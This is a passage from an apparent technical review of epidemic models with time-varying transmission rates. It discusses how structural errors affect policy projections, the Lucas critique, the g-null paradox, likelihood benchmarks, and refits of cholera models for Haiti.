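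For immunity, the correction factor is the ratio of the two susceptible counts, which can change quickly in a large epidemic. Suppose a disease leaves no immunity and its transmission rate varies smoothly over the year by 10% around its average. A modeller wrongly fits an SIR model, in which about 1% of the susceptible group catches the disease each week. The estimated β(t) then peaks about nine weeks after the true rate does, when the true rate is falling by 1% a week. If the true rate varies by 30%, the delay is about three weeks. If it varies by only 5%, it never falls by 1% a week, so the estimate has no peak. The agreement on timing in the influenza study therefore need not hold for epidemics that infect a large share of the population.

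In *Compartmental Disease Models with Time-Varying Transmission Rates*, Inouzhe Valdes, Rodríguez-Álvarez and colleagues (2023) tested models on a simulated epidemic, for which the true values were known. They simulated two waves over 100 days using a model with an exposed compartment and three successive infectious stages, then fitted that model and three simpler ones. All four reproduced the daily cases almost identically and recovered the two waves in transmission. But the 95% ranges for the reproduction number missed the true values in the two models without an exposed compartment, while those in the other two came very close to covering them.

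They also changed the recovery rate, which Wang and Wang had kept fixed. Setting the mean infectious period to 5 or 20 days instead of the true 10 changed the height and timing of the transmission peak. This makes sense because β(t) depends on the number of people currently infectious, and the infectious period determines how far back to count past infections.

Some modellers avoid compartments and estimate the reproduction number directly from cases. They still need the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) derives the interval that an SEIR model implies and shows that this input encodes a specific compartmental structure, so choosing an interval brings back some of the assumptions the modeller hoped to avoid.

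### When the number of susceptible people is unknown

For long records of a recurring disease, the main practical obstacle is knowing how many people were susceptible at the start. Jagan and colleagues studied this by simulating 20 years of weekly reports from measles-like epidemics in a population of one million. An error in the starting number fades as the people alive at the start die, but in their simulations it would take about 58 years to shrink tenfold.

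The peak-to-peak technique relies on the idea that if epidemics recur in a regular cycle, the susceptible group should be about the same size at each matching peak. The modeller guesses its size at the first peak, calculates forward to the last one and uses the result as a better guess for the first. This is repeated until the number settles. In one example the initial guess was four times too high, and 25 rounds brought the error down to 1.4%. Over 1,000 simulated epidemics the median error was 0.9%, and 90% of the errors lay between −11.9% and 12.5%. Each round takes about a second for a thousand years of weekly data.

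This largely solves the problem for diseases with regular cycles, but established diseases with irregular outbreaks remain difficult. A new pathogen may be easier because almost everyone is susceptible at the start.

Persistent errors distort the method's estimates much more. When Jagan and colleagues set the birth rate 7% too high, the typical error in β(t) exceeded 30%, and when they set it 7% too low, the error exceeded 100%. The errors are this large because measles leaves few people susceptible. The simulated city has about 50,000 susceptible people, replenished by 40,000 births a year. Missing 7% of those births leaves out roughly 2,700 people a year, and after 20 years the model has about 37,000 too few susceptible people, even after allowing for deaths.

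Jagan and colleagues treat this as an input error, but leaving a flow out of the model would have the same effect. Births and fading immunity both add people to the susceptible group. If 7% of new susceptible people were recovered people who had lost their immunity, an SIR model with a perfect birth record would go wrong by just as much. Free rates may therefore absorb a missing flow over one influenza season but fail badly over 20 years of a highly contagious disease. The failure can be visible, because the calculated number of susceptible people may turn negative. Jagan and colleagues advise checking the birth and reporting rates when this happens, but a missing flow could also be the cause.

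### Three ways to model changing behaviour

Modellers probably fold changes in behaviour into β(t) more often than any other process. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three explicit ways of representing it. Each starts from the same SEIR model with ten age groups:

- The mobility model reduces contacts according to Google's data on people's movements. If mobility falls by half, contacts fall to a quarter, because both people in a possible contact are moving around less.
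- The compartment model adds a group of cautious susceptible people, who are less likely to catch the virus. People join it as reported deaths rise and later drift back.
- The third model has no such group and reduces everyone's infection rate by a formula based on recent and cumulative deaths.

Gozzi and colleagues fitted the three models to weekly deaths in the first COVID-19 wave in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. All three broadly reproduced the shape of the epidemics. The compartment model had the smallest average error in seven of the nine places. After a penalty for extra parameters, though, the mobility model was the most probable in five places and the compartment model in four.

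In London the three models gave similar estimates of R0, from 2.4 to 2.8. In Santiago the mobility and compartment models fitted about equally well, with average errors of 24% and 25% of mean weekly deaths, but their estimates of R0 were 4.20 and 1.87. Those values imply herd immunity thresholds of 76% and 47%. Gozzi and colleagues conclude that such estimates describe the disease within a particular model and are not intrinsic properties of the pathogen.

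Estimates of the reproduction number were again more reliable for timing than for level. The three models mostly agreed on when it fell below 1, except in Bogotá and Gauteng. Movement there dropped in early 2020 while cases and deaths kept rising, so the mobility model put the turning point too early. Using real behavioural data did not guarantee a more accurate account of transmission.

Gozzi and colleagues did not test models with a freely varying β(t), so their results bear on the first view only indirectly. But the results suggest that a rough account of behaviour can be good enough for short forecasts. For each week of the wave, they fitted the models to the data so far and predicted the next four weeks. They compared these forecasts with a baseline that repeats the latest weekly count, using a score that penalises both misses and overly wide ranges, so lower is better. The median score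 was 0.64 of the baseline's for the compartment model, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the third. The compartment model beat the baseline in nearly 70% of its forecasts, and the others in about 60%. Some models did worse than the baseline in particular places, such as the mobility model in Bogotá.

### From tracking to forecasting and policy

To forecast with a free β(t), the modeller has to decide what it will do next. The simplest choice is to keep the latest value, which is reasonable while behaviour changes slowly but can fail quickly. Brouwer and colleagues' April 2021 projection for Michigan with unchanged transmission gave a median of 14,200 reported cases after four weeks (95% range 4,600 to 30,700). Even their scenario with 25% less transmission was too pessimistic. What happened matched a 45% fall in transmission, although the model had fit the preceding weeks well. According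 to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, forecasters generally accept that accuracy drops rapidly beyond a month, partly because contact rates can change fast.

The case for short forecasts is nevertheless fairly strong. Over a few weeks the number of susceptible people usually changes little, so two models with different assumptions about immunity will give similar predictions if they start from the same recent cases and carry the same trend forward.

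Assessing interventions is harder, although Cazelles and colleagues recommend free rates for it, as do Wang and Wang. Wang and Wang compared transmission curves but did not estimate any intervention's effect, and Cazelles and colleagues point to earlier work on HIV and Ebola. A sudden drop in β(t) is more trustworthy evidence of an intervention's effect than a slow drift, because a missing flow such as fading immunity changes the susceptible group gradually and can't produce a sharp fall within days. But voluntary caution or a change in testing can produce one.

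The Basque Country's COVID-19 data illustrate the difficulty. Inouzhe Valdes and colleagues estimated that the reproduction number was consistently below 1 during three periods between February 2020 and January 2021. Two of these periods coincided with lockdowns, and the other began some time after the authorities declared a health emergency. In the first three waves, however, transmission had probably peaked before the restrictions began. The researchers describe this pattern but do not treat it as an estimate of the measures' effect.

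Even a correct estimate of a past effect would not be enough to project the effects of a different policy. For a vaccination campaign, a modeller also needs to know how many people are still susceptible, how long immunity will last and how people's behaviour will change. A close fit to past cases can leave all of these undetermined.

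## Second view: projections need the right mechanism, whatever the fit

Modellers who take the second view can agree that a freely varying β(t) tracks an epidemic well and supports a forecast for the next few weeks, but they object to using it to project what happens under a new policy. When a model leaves out a process, the fitted β(t) absorbs the effect that process had under past conditions. If the new policy changes the process, the fitted β(t) no longer applies.

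For example, an SIR model of a disease that leaves no immunity has too few susceptible people, and its fitted β is too high by the same factor. Anyone who projects with that β assumes that the factor will stay the same.

### Two models of one city

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 are infectious and the recovery rate γ is 0.2 per day. Each day 2,000 people recover and 2,000 catch the infection. There have been 600,000 infections so far.

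One modeller thinks immunity is permanent and uses SIR. Subtracting past infections leaves 400,000 susceptible people, and the formula β = Ny/(SI) gives a transmission rate of 0.5 per day. Another thinks infection leaves no immunity and uses SIS. In that model everyone who is not infectious now is susceptible, so there are 990,000 susceptible people and β is 0.202 per day. Both modellers let β(t) vary in the past, so both models match every earlier day as well as today.

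Officials are considering three changes: cutting contacts by 30%, giving a perfect vaccine to 200,000 people who have never been infected, or lifting restrictions, which would double contacts.

| | SIR | SIS |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per day now | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Just after a 30% cut in contacts | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Just after vaccinating 200,000 people | 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Further infections in total if the cut in contacts lasts | 21,000 | 24,000 |
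| Further infections in total after vaccination | 9,500 | 41,000 |
| Reproduction number after contacts double | 2 | 2 |
| Most people infectious at once after contacts double | 71,000 | 505,000 |

The cut in contacts multiplies β by 0.7 in both models, so new infections immediately fall to 1,400 in each. The totals also stay close, because the outbreak dies out before the susceptible group changes much.

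Vaccination removes 200,000 people from the susceptible group, which is half the group in the SIR model but only a fifth in the SIS model. The gap between the models then widens because infections fall much faster in the SIR model. Vaccination prevents more infections than the cut in contacts in the SIR model but fewer in the SIS model, both on the first day and over the whole outbreak.

If SIS is right, the SIR modeller can still match the cases that follow the campaign, but only by raising β from 0.5 to 0.8 on the day of vaccination. Someone who later saw that increase might conclude that vaccinated people had become careless, even though the transmission rate had not changed.

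When contacts double, cases rise at almost the same rate in both models for the first few days. The SIR epidemic then runs short of susceptible people and ends after about 325,000 more infections. The SIS epidemic continues indefinitely, settling at about half the population infectious and 101,000 new infections a day.

This structural error therefore does not affect the answers to some policy questions. The immediate effect of a change in contacts depends only on the product βS, which is the same in both models. The effect of isolating a given share of infectious people is also unaffected, because I is the same in both. The error matters if the policy directly changes the number of susceptible people, as vaccination does, or if the projection runs long enough for infections to deplete the susceptible population.

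### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar argument in the 1970s. Their large statistical models forecast the next few quarters well, and governments also used them to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued in 1976 that success at the first task was no evidence of reliability at the second. He wrote the models of the time in a general form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

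Here y is the state of the economy, x includes the policy, e is a random shock and θ is a set of parameters estimated from past data. Economists compared policies by changing x and holding θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ reflects how people make decisions, which depends partly on the policies they expect. A new policy therefore changes θ as well as x.

His best-known example concerns inflation. In his model, businesses produce more than usual when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes part of the general rise for stronger demand for its own product. If average inflation stays constant for years, the data show a stable relationship between higher inflation and higher output. But if a government then raises inflation permanently to increase output, output returns to normal once people expect the higher rate. A model fitted to the earlier data would match them well, but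 the relationship it describes holds only while expectations stay the same.

Lucas also discussed models whose parameters drift, which are similar to models with a free β(t). The economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had proposed letting θ follow a random walk, much as Cazelles and colleagues do with the logarithm of the transmission rate. Lucas accepted that this improves short-term forecasts. But a random walk can move any distance in the long run, so a model can have small errors next quarter and still leave unlimited uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects. He also thought that part of the drift came from people adapting to changing conditions, so a modeller who treats it as random will miss how it responds to a new policy.

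Lucas argued that some policies change such a model's parameters at once, so it may be unsafe to use even for a few quarters. He called the hope that people adapt slowly enough for the model to stay reliable in the short term "false and misleading". For example, if a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people keep spending roughly as before while their disposable income falls, so the share of it that they spend jumps immediately.

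The same logic applies to the city example, but expectations play no part there, since the number of susceptible people changes whatever anyone believes. Behaviour during an epidemic is closer to Lucas's own case. Suppose a lockdown halves contacts, but worry about infection would have cut them by 30% on its own. A modeller who credits the whole fall to the lockdown will predict that β doubles when it ends. If people are still just as worried, β will rise by only 40%. The dispute over England's lockdowns also concerns how much of a fall in transmission to credit to the law.

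Bisin and Moro respond to the critique by modelling the decisions themselves in *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2020). In their model, people who fear infection limit their social contacts as the disease spreads, and schools and workplaces allow more remote attendance. This lets behaviour change with the policy, but the projection's accuracy then depends on whether the assumed decision rules are right.

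The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect errors without showing how large they will be. That has to come from particular cases.

### How long people stay infectious

One example is the SEIR model's assumption, which few users notice, that infectious people recover at a constant rate γ. Their chance of recovering today is then the same however long they have been infectious, so infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. If the mean is five days, 18% of people recover within a day and 14% are still infectious after ten. This is unrealistic for most infections, whose durations cluster around the mean.

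Wearing, Rohani and Keeling (2005), in *Appropriate Models for the Management of Infectious Diseases*, studied what this assumption does to policy advice. They made the durations more realistic by dividing the infectious compartment into n stages, which people pass through in turn at a rate of nγ each. The mean stays at 1/γ, but the durations cluster more tightly as n increases. They divided the exposed compartment into m stages in the same way. If λ is the early growth rate of an epidemic, then

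R0 = λ[1 + λ/(σm)]^m / {γ[1 − (1 + λ/(γn))^(−n)]}

Suppose infections grow exponentially at a rate of 100 per year, or about 0.27 per day, and the exposed and infectious periods both average a week. For this same growth rate, the formula gives an R0 of about 8.5 if both periods are exponentially distributed, about 15 if both last exactly a week for everyone, and only 2.9 if there is no exposed compartment and the infectious period is exponentially distributed. *Anchoring the mean generation time in the SEIR to mitigate biases* (2023) proposes to reduce this kind of bias by fixing the average time between a person's infection and the infections they cause.

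Wearing and colleagues then used least squares to fit several models to a 1978 influenza outbreak among 763 boys at an English boarding school, estimating the transmission rate and the average latent and infectious periods. An SIR model and an SEIR model with two stages in each period produced similar-looking curves, but R0 was 3.74 in the first and 35.9 in the second. Those values would put the herd immunity threshold at 73% and 97%. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the small population.

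Neither number is a good estimate of how contagious the virus was. When Wearing and colleagues instead calculated R0 for the SEIR model from the early growth rate, using the same average periods, they got 16.9. *Efficient data augmentation for fitting stochastic epidemic models to prevalence data* (2016) cautions that both fits came from models without randomness, which do not properly account for the distribution of the data. Wearing and colleagues treated the data as new cases, but *The 1978 English boarding school influenza outbreak* (Avilov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes them as the number of boys confined to bed each day.

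Avilov and colleagues also found that SIR and SEIR models that start with every boy susceptible end with nearly all of them infected. The school reported 512 infections, or 67% of the boys. Li writes in *An Epidemic Enigma* that earlier examples fitted an SIR model to the outbreak without checking this total. Those models therefore matched the curve but overestimated the number of boys infected. Avilov and colleagues matched the total with a model that has separate compartments for boys in bed and boys convalescing, non-exponential periods, and about 249 boys immune from the start. This model has an R0 of 8.1.

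Wearing and colleagues also simulated an epidemic among a million susceptible people, in which health workers isolated infectious people after a two-day delay and quarantined some of their contacts. One version of the model had exponentially distributed latent and infectious periods, and the other divided each period into ten stages. The exponential version overestimated how effective isolation would be.

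As a simplified example, suppose the infectious period averages five days and health workers isolate everyone who is still infectious after two. If every case lasts exactly five days, isolation leaves two days of transmission per person, or 40% of the original amount. If the periods are exponentially distributed, a third of people have recovered by day two, but the rest would have stayed infectious for another five days on average. Isolation cuts these long cases short and leaves only 33% of transmission. With an R0 of 2.8, isolation would lower the reproduction number to 0.92 in the exponential model, so the outbreak would die out, but only to 1.12 in the fixed-period model, so it would keep growing.

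The bias from assuming exponential periods can also make control look less effective. This happens when the exposed period is long compared with the quarantine and health workers isolate few infectious people, because more people then leave quarantine before they become infectious.

Wearing and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same transmission rate and average periods instead of fitting each to the same outbreak. Their comparison shows that the assumed distribution affects the predicted benefit of isolation, but it doesn't show that two equally good fits would disagree by this much. In a fast-growing epidemic, fitting could make the exponential SEIR model's projections worse, because the model would also underestimate R0.

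Economists made a cruder mistake about timing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of their SIR models set the infectious period to 18 days, because people who die of the disease survive roughly that long after infection. Bar-On, Baron and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19*, put the infectious period at four days, after a three-day latent period. They then used each kind of model to find the best time for a lockdown. Lockdowns timed with the slower models led to hundreds of thousands more deaths and about 20% more lost output. But the usual SIR version could not reproduce New York City's deaths, so a test of fit would have exposed the error. The case is therefore good evidence that structural errors can do serious harm, but weaker evidence about errors that a good fit hides.

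### When a model finds an effect that does not exist

Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to estimate causes from data, raise a problem that remains even when the modeller includes the policy in the equations. A common approach is to make transmission depend on it:

β(t) = β exp(δA(t))

Here A(t) is the strictness of the policy on day t and δ measures its effect. The modeller chooses β and δ to match recorded cases, then changes A(t) to project the outcome of another policy. Bong, Ventura and Wasserman (2024), in *Addressing the Null Paradox in Epidemic Models*, call this an augmented epidemic model. They point out that modellers use it during fitting to describe observed data, and during projection to describe what would happen if someone set the policy. A model that is adequate for fitting can be wrong for projection.

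The familiar reason is confounding. Governments tighten restrictions when hospitals fill up, so strict policies can coincide with many deaths without causing them. The usual remedy is to record what governments were reacting to and include it in the model. The null paradox is one way this remedy can itself create a false effect.

In a hypothetical example, everyone ignores a stay-at-home order, so it has no effect on deaths, but it does lead people to search for the virus online. Public worry, which nobody records, also increases searches and leads people to avoid infection. The order is in force in half of all weeks, and worry is high in half, independently of the order. There are 50 deaths in a week of high worry and 100 in any other week. Searches are high whenever the order is in force, worry is high, or both. The modeller includes searches in the model because the government considers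 them when it decides on later orders.

In the high-search weeks without an order, people were always worried, and each week had 50 deaths. The high-search weeks with an order include some when people were worried and some when they weren't, and they average 75 deaths. Comparing weeks with the same level of searches therefore makes the order appear to add 25 deaths, though it has no effect.

A complete calculation removes the error by also accounting for how the order changes searches. With an order, searches are always high and deaths average 75. Without one, half the weeks have high searches and 50 deaths, and the other half have low searches and 100 deaths, so deaths again average 75.

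The two influences cancel exactly here, but in most fitted models they can't. If orders vary in strictness, deaths in a typical model change linearly with strictness, while the probability of high searches follows an S-shaped curve. A sloping line can't cancel an S-shaped curve at every level of strictness, so the model shows some effect of the order even though there is none.

The statistician James Robins identified the problem in 1986. More data do not help, because the probability of wrongly rejecting "no effect" approaches 1 as a trial grows (*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, 2015). The problem affects any nonlinear model that has a fixed set of parameters and describes each step in terms of earlier ones. *Causal Inference in the Time of Covid-19* (2021) says that most epidemic models are of this kind.

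Bong and colleagues call a hidden variable such as worry a phantom. Unlike a confounder, it does not influence the policy directly. They simulated 120-day outbreaks with a phantom, 200 for each of 21 values of the policy's true effect. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood, the standard method, gave biased estimates, including a clear effect when the true effect was zero. The bias disappeared when they stopped the phantom from affecting transmission. They found a similar bias with an SEIR model, but there they used a regression that only approximates maximum likelihood.

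Their proposed correction keeps the epidemic model but changes how the modeller estimates its parameters. The modeller fixes the policy history, runs the model many times and averages the results, which gives the expected outcome ψ(t) under that history. The parameters are then the values that solve

Σ h(t) [Y(t) − ψ(t)] W(t) = 0

where Y(t) is the recorded outcome and h(t) is a function of the policy, chosen to give one equation for each unknown parameter. The weight W(t) is a product with one factor for each day up to t:

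probability of that day's policy given past policies / probability of that day's policy given past policies, outcomes and covariates

The weights give less influence to periods when the policy was a predictable response to the epidemic and more to periods when it was unexpected. In the weighted data, policy no longer depends on the state of the epidemic, somewhat as in a randomised trial. Searches affect only the weights, so the estimate doesn't use the misleading comparison among high-search weeks. In the example, the order was independent of everything else, so all the weights are 1 and a simple comparison correctly gives 75 deaths with or without the order.

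The correction removed the phantom bias in both simulations, although in the first one the confidence intervals still missed the true effect too often. Bong and colleagues also applied it to COVID-19 deaths in 30 US states from February to August 2020, using phone data on how many people spent the working day away from home. The corrected estimate of mobility's effect on deaths was smaller than the maximum likelihood estimate in 24 states. This suggests that maximum likelihood exaggerated the effect, but the true effect is unknown, so the difference could have another cause.

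The method requires modellers to have measured everything that influences both the policy and the outcome. Because it multiplies many probabilities, a few enormous weights can dominate the estimate. Bong and colleagues accept that causal inference may be infeasible with one short series, which is often all that health officials have early in an outbreak.

*Revisiting the g-null paradox* (McGrath, Young and Hernán, 2021) instead emphasises avoiding overly simple models for the steps in the calculation, because more flexible curves can come closer to cancelling. This is sensible for a study that follows many patients, but Bong and colleagues argue that a fully flexible model is impractical for a single epidemic recorded over many days.

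Neither remedy adds a missing flow to the model. If the modeller uses SIR for a disease that leaves no immunity, the weighted equation finds the best approximation an SIR model allows. The model would still have too few susceptible people and overestimate the benefit of vaccination.

### Which mechanisms a projection needs

One objection to the second view is that no model contains every mechanism, and adding more can make predictions worse. The boarding school outbreak supports this. In *Model fit vs. predictive reliability*, Tverskoi and Rempala (2025) re-examined the detailed model by Avilov and colleagues and found that its R0 estimate depended heavily on how much of the data they used, and that it predicted poorly early in the outbreak. A simpler SIR model with randomness fitted the full record slightly less well but gave more stable predictions. In *Modeling for a purpose*, Li also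 prefers simple models for prediction and policy advice, but wants modellers to check them against independent data before running scenarios.

The second view can accept all of this, because it only requires the mechanisms that the policy question touches. For a two-week cut in contacts, the modeller in the city example does not need to know how long immunity lasts. For the immediate effect of vaccination, the only missing fact is the number of susceptible people, S:

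new infections per day = 2,000 × (1 − 200,000/S)

Vaccination beats the 30% cut in contacts on the first day if S is below about 667,000. An antibody survey might not settle this, because antibodies show who has had the infection, and under SIS those people can catch it again. Data on reinfections would be more useful. To project the next year, the modeller would also need to know how fast immunity fades.

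Other policies depend on different mechanisms. The effect of isolating cases depends on how infectious periods vary around their mean, and the effect of a quarantine rule depends on how long people take to become infectious. Longer projections depend on more mechanisms, and almost any policy may change how cautious people are. Getting the necessary mechanisms right for a long projection can therefore be nearly as hard as building a complete model.

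The mechanism's rate also has to be right. Inspecting the flow graph can reveal that a model has no path from recovered back to susceptible, but a model that has the path and assumes immunity lasts 50 years will give almost the same one-year projection as SIR.

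## Third view: wrong models are caught by stricter tests of fit

The statistician Edward Ionides and his colleagues question whether these models fit the data well. In their view, many models that modellers call well calibrated have passed only a weak test, often a look at a plot, and a proper statistical test would have shown that something was missing. People who hold the first two views mostly accept that the model fits and argue about how much weight to give the fit.

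In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) raised a similar concern about Ebola models, warning that some common fitting practices produce large errors and too much confidence in the results, so that the errors "mask their own presence". Wheeler, Rosengart and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for stricter testing in *Informing policy via dynamic models*, where they refitted three models of cholera in Haiti after the original projections had gone wrong. They accept the Lucas critique and agree that policy projections need a mechanism, but they also want the mechanism to describe the existing data about as well as a simple statistical model does.

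### The likelihood of a partly observed epidemic

Nobody observes infections directly, so these models have two parts. One simulates the hidden epidemic, with some randomness, and the other describes how infections turn into reported cases. The likelihood is the probability of the recorded counts, taking into account every hidden epidemic that the model could produce. Its logarithm is a sum with one term for each week:

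log L = Σ log p(this week's count | all earlier counts)

Each term measures how well the model forecasts one week from the weeks before it. Modellers usually calculate these terms with a particle filter, the kind of method Cazelles and colleagues used to estimate β(t). The filter drops simulated epidemics that predict a week badly and copies those that predict it well. It calculates the probability for each week by averaging over the simulations before dropping any.

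Unlike a sum of squared errors, the likelihood also depends on how certain the forecast was. Suppose the central forecast is 100 cases and 150 occur. That count is about 33,000 times as probable under a forecast with a standard deviation of 50 as under one with a standard deviation of 10. A model whose curve passes close to the data can therefore score very poorly if its stated uncertainty is too small.

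This is one reason to include noise in the transmission process. If a model predicts 10,000 infections in a week and each occurs independently, chance typically changes the total by only about 100, or 1%. Real transmission varies more because of storms, festivals and many other factors. Modellers can allow for this by multiplying the transmission rate by a random factor that averages 1. Without such noise, they can explain an unusual week only by treating it as a reporting error or distorting the model's parameters. The noise is less flexible than a random walk in β(t) because each week's draw is independent, so a correction doesn't carry over to the next week.

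### A benchmark with no disease in it

A log-likelihood of −17,333 means little on its own, since it depends on the amount of data and the units. It needs a comparison. Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical benchmark that predicts each week's cases from the previous week's:

expected cases this week = a + b × (cases last week)

They gave the counts a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than pure chance would produce. The benchmark does not include immunity, water or vaccines, so a detailed cholera model that does much worse is evidently failing to describe something important in the data. They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to allow for differences in complexity. The AIC is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so a lower value is better.

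Wheeler and colleagues do not require a mechanistic model to beat every statistical benchmark, because statistical models are built only to fit the data. But they found 32 papers that used dynamic models to study cholera in Haiti, and none compared its model's fit with that of a statistical benchmark.

Epidemic models can meet this standard. *Scalable calibration of individual-based epidemic models through categorical approximations* (2025) compared a model that simulates individuals separately with two regressions. The model's log-likelihood was −17,947, compared with −20,859 for a regression with the same coefficients everywhere and −18,867 for one with separate coefficients for each local authority. Allowing extra randomness raised the model's log-likelihood by another 20 to 39 units but required a lot of computation.

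Benchmarks also need checking. *Poisson approximate likelihood compared to the particle filter* (2024) re-examined a study that had found its mechanistic models superior to a benchmark with an AIC of 23,043. When the benchmark's AIC was calculated on the data the study had actually fitted, it was 12,751, better than the mechanistic model's.

A low log-likelihood doesn't always mean that a model's structure is wrong, because the search for parameter values may have stopped too early. For one model discussed in *Automatic Differentiation for Inference on Partially Observed Markov Process Models* (2024), researchers reached a log-likelihood of −3,748.6 only eight years after the model appeared, and with much computation. An earlier search had ended 20 units lower.

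Because the log-likelihood is a sum, modellers can see where a poor score comes from. *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for networks of biological populations* (2023) subtracts the benchmark's score from the model's for each city at each date and calls the difference an anomaly. Some cities had large anomalies, and while looking for the cause, the researchers found incorrect population figures in their data. In the study with the miscalculated benchmark, the same technique showed that the modellers had fixed the starting conditions at values incompatible with the early counts.

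### Filtered and free simulations

A plot of the model against the data can mislead if it shows the output of a particle filter. Suppose real cases stay at 100 a week but a wrong model makes them grow by 20% a week. The first forecast is about 120. When the count of 100 comes in, the filter keeps the simulations that came out low, so the next forecast starts from near 100 again. The filtered curve stays close to the data indefinitely, but a fresh simulation without these corrections reaches about 620 cases by week ten.

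The likelihood uses the forecasts made before each correction, so the error does lower it. But if the model includes enough noise to make a 20% miss unremarkable, the error may reduce the log-likelihood by only about half a unit a week. In the fresh simulation, the misses accumulate and become obvious.

In a posterior predictive check, the modeller draws parameter values from the range that the data support, simulates many epidemics from the start without adjusting them to the data along the way, and compares them with the real one. Useful comparisons include the size of the peak, the total number of cases and the number of weeks without cases. If hardly any of the simulations resemble the real epidemic, the model does not explain it, even if the filtered curve fits the data well.

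Comparing the simulated and recorded curves by eye is a weak test of fit. The original simulations for Haiti looked much like the recorded epidemic, but the models' likelihoods were far below what the same models could achieve.

### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera reached Haiti in October 2010, and by January 2020 the country had reported more than 820,000 cases and nearly 10,000 deaths. An oral vaccine existed but was scarce. In *Achieving coordinated national immunity and cholera elimination in Haiti through vaccination*, Lee, Chao and colleagues (2020) brought together four modelling teams to estimate what vaccination campaigns of different sizes would accomplish.

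Model 1 treated the country as a single population. Model 2 divided it into its ten departments, or regions, and included contaminated water but no randomness in the epidemic itself. Model 3 also included departments and contaminated water, but had some randomness and used rainfall to drive transmission. Model 4 simulated individual people. The teams calibrated their models to weekly reports up to January 2019 and projected the next ten years. They defined elimination as less than one infection, reported or not, over at least 52 consecutive weeks.

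Across the four models, the probability of elimination within five years was 0–18% without further vaccination, 0–33% with a campaign in the two worst-affected departments, and 35–100% with a two-year nationwide campaign. The teams agreed that only a nationwide campaign offered a high chance of success. But Haiti confirmed no cases from February 2019 until September 2022, without any such campaign.

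Signs of trouble appeared before the projections began. In the last week of data, Haiti reported 37 cases, while the models' median estimates ranged from 20 to 832. Their estimates of the share of Haitians who were still susceptible ranged from 40% to 93%. So although the four teams agreed, they had very different estimates of what had already happened.

In December 2020 the journal published two critical letters and a reply, which *Cholera in Haiti Controversy* reproduces. Rebaudet, Gaudart and Piarroux blamed unrealistic models. They doubted that people without symptoms spread much cholera, and that the bacteria survive for long in Haiti's environment, as three of the models assumed. They also objected that no model included the nearly 50,000 local interventions since 2013, in which teams responded to cases with measures such as soap and water chlorination. They had a stake in this point,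 because the health ministry and UNICEF had engaged their hospitals to support that programme.

Henrys, Lerebours and colleagues criticised the definition of elimination, asking what surveillance system could ever certify that there were no unreported infections. They also pointed out that nearly 2,000 consecutive stool samples had tested negative since February 2019.

In their reply, Lee and colleagues acknowledged that few of their simulations had projected the absence of confirmed cases. But they thought surveillance might be missing cases, since one laboratory had cultured only 183 samples in the first 33 weeks of 2020 for a region of 3.8 million people. They defended their definition on the grounds that a simulation can count infections directly. They also argued that the fitted transmission rates already included the effect of the local interventions, because the models had estimated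 transmission with those measures in place.

That last argument is close to the first view, and it holds only if the effect stays constant. If the interventions were still reducing transmission, a rate fitted to past data would be too high for the future. The strict definition of elimination can't be the whole explanation either, because the models' median estimates of reported cases were already too high in the last year of data.

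### Refitting three of the models

Wheeler and colleagues offered a third explanation, that the teams had not fitted or checked their models carefully enough. They refitted Models 1 to 3 using the same data and much of the same code. They also reconstructed the likelihoods, because the original study had not published them.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original log-likelihood | −3,030.9 at best | −29,367.4 | −33,832.6 |
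| Refitted log-likelihood | −2,728.1 | −21,957.3 | −17,332.9 |
| Original AIC | 6,101.8 at best | 58,746.9 | 67,723.2 |
| Refitted AIC | 5,486.3 | 43,926.5 | 34,733.9 |
| Benchmark AIC | 5,585.3 | 36,961.0 | 35,945.2 |

All three original models did worse than their benchmarks. After refitting, Models 1 and 3 did better than their benchmarks, but Model 2 still did much worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original Model 3, because its team had fitted it to only part of the data. On that part alone, refitting raised the log-likelihood from −9,721.2 to −7,219.5.

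For Model 1, most of the gain came from a longer computer search for the best parameters. On average, refitting made each week's count about twice as probable under the model. Wheeler and colleagues also added a gradual trend in transmission and noise that varies weekly transmission by roughly 10% in the fitted model. The best estimate of the trend was a 7.3% fall over the whole outbreak (95% interval 1.8% to 17.9%). The fitted seasonal pattern followed Haiti's rainfall, which is modest independent support for the model because it had no rainfall data.

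The original Model 3 had a more basic problem. No available method could fit its ten linked departments together, so the team fitted a simplified version in which each department responded to the recorded cases in the others. They then used the resulting parameters to make projections with the linked version, although those parameters are unlikely to be the best ones for it.

The team had also let the reporting rate change on January 1, 2018, and it fell from 97% to 9.7%. This in effect treated much of the recent decline in cases as worse reporting, so the simulated population had far more cholera than the records suggested. The team cited a change in the case definition, but Wheeler and colleagues found no evidence for such a large drop and removed it.

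With a newer algorithm, Wheeler and colleagues fitted the linked version directly. Its log-likelihood of −17,549 was higher than the benchmark's −17,933, but they also examined the scores by week and department. Many departments, Sud in particular, had unusually poor scores around October 2016, when Hurricane Matthew struck. The model's rainfall effect was too weak to account for the surge in cases. Wheeler and colleagues added a temporary rise in waterborne transmission in Sud and Grand'Anse, the two departments hit hardest. This raised the log-likelihood by 216, whereas an increase of about 5 would have justified the four extra parameters at the usual 5% significance level.

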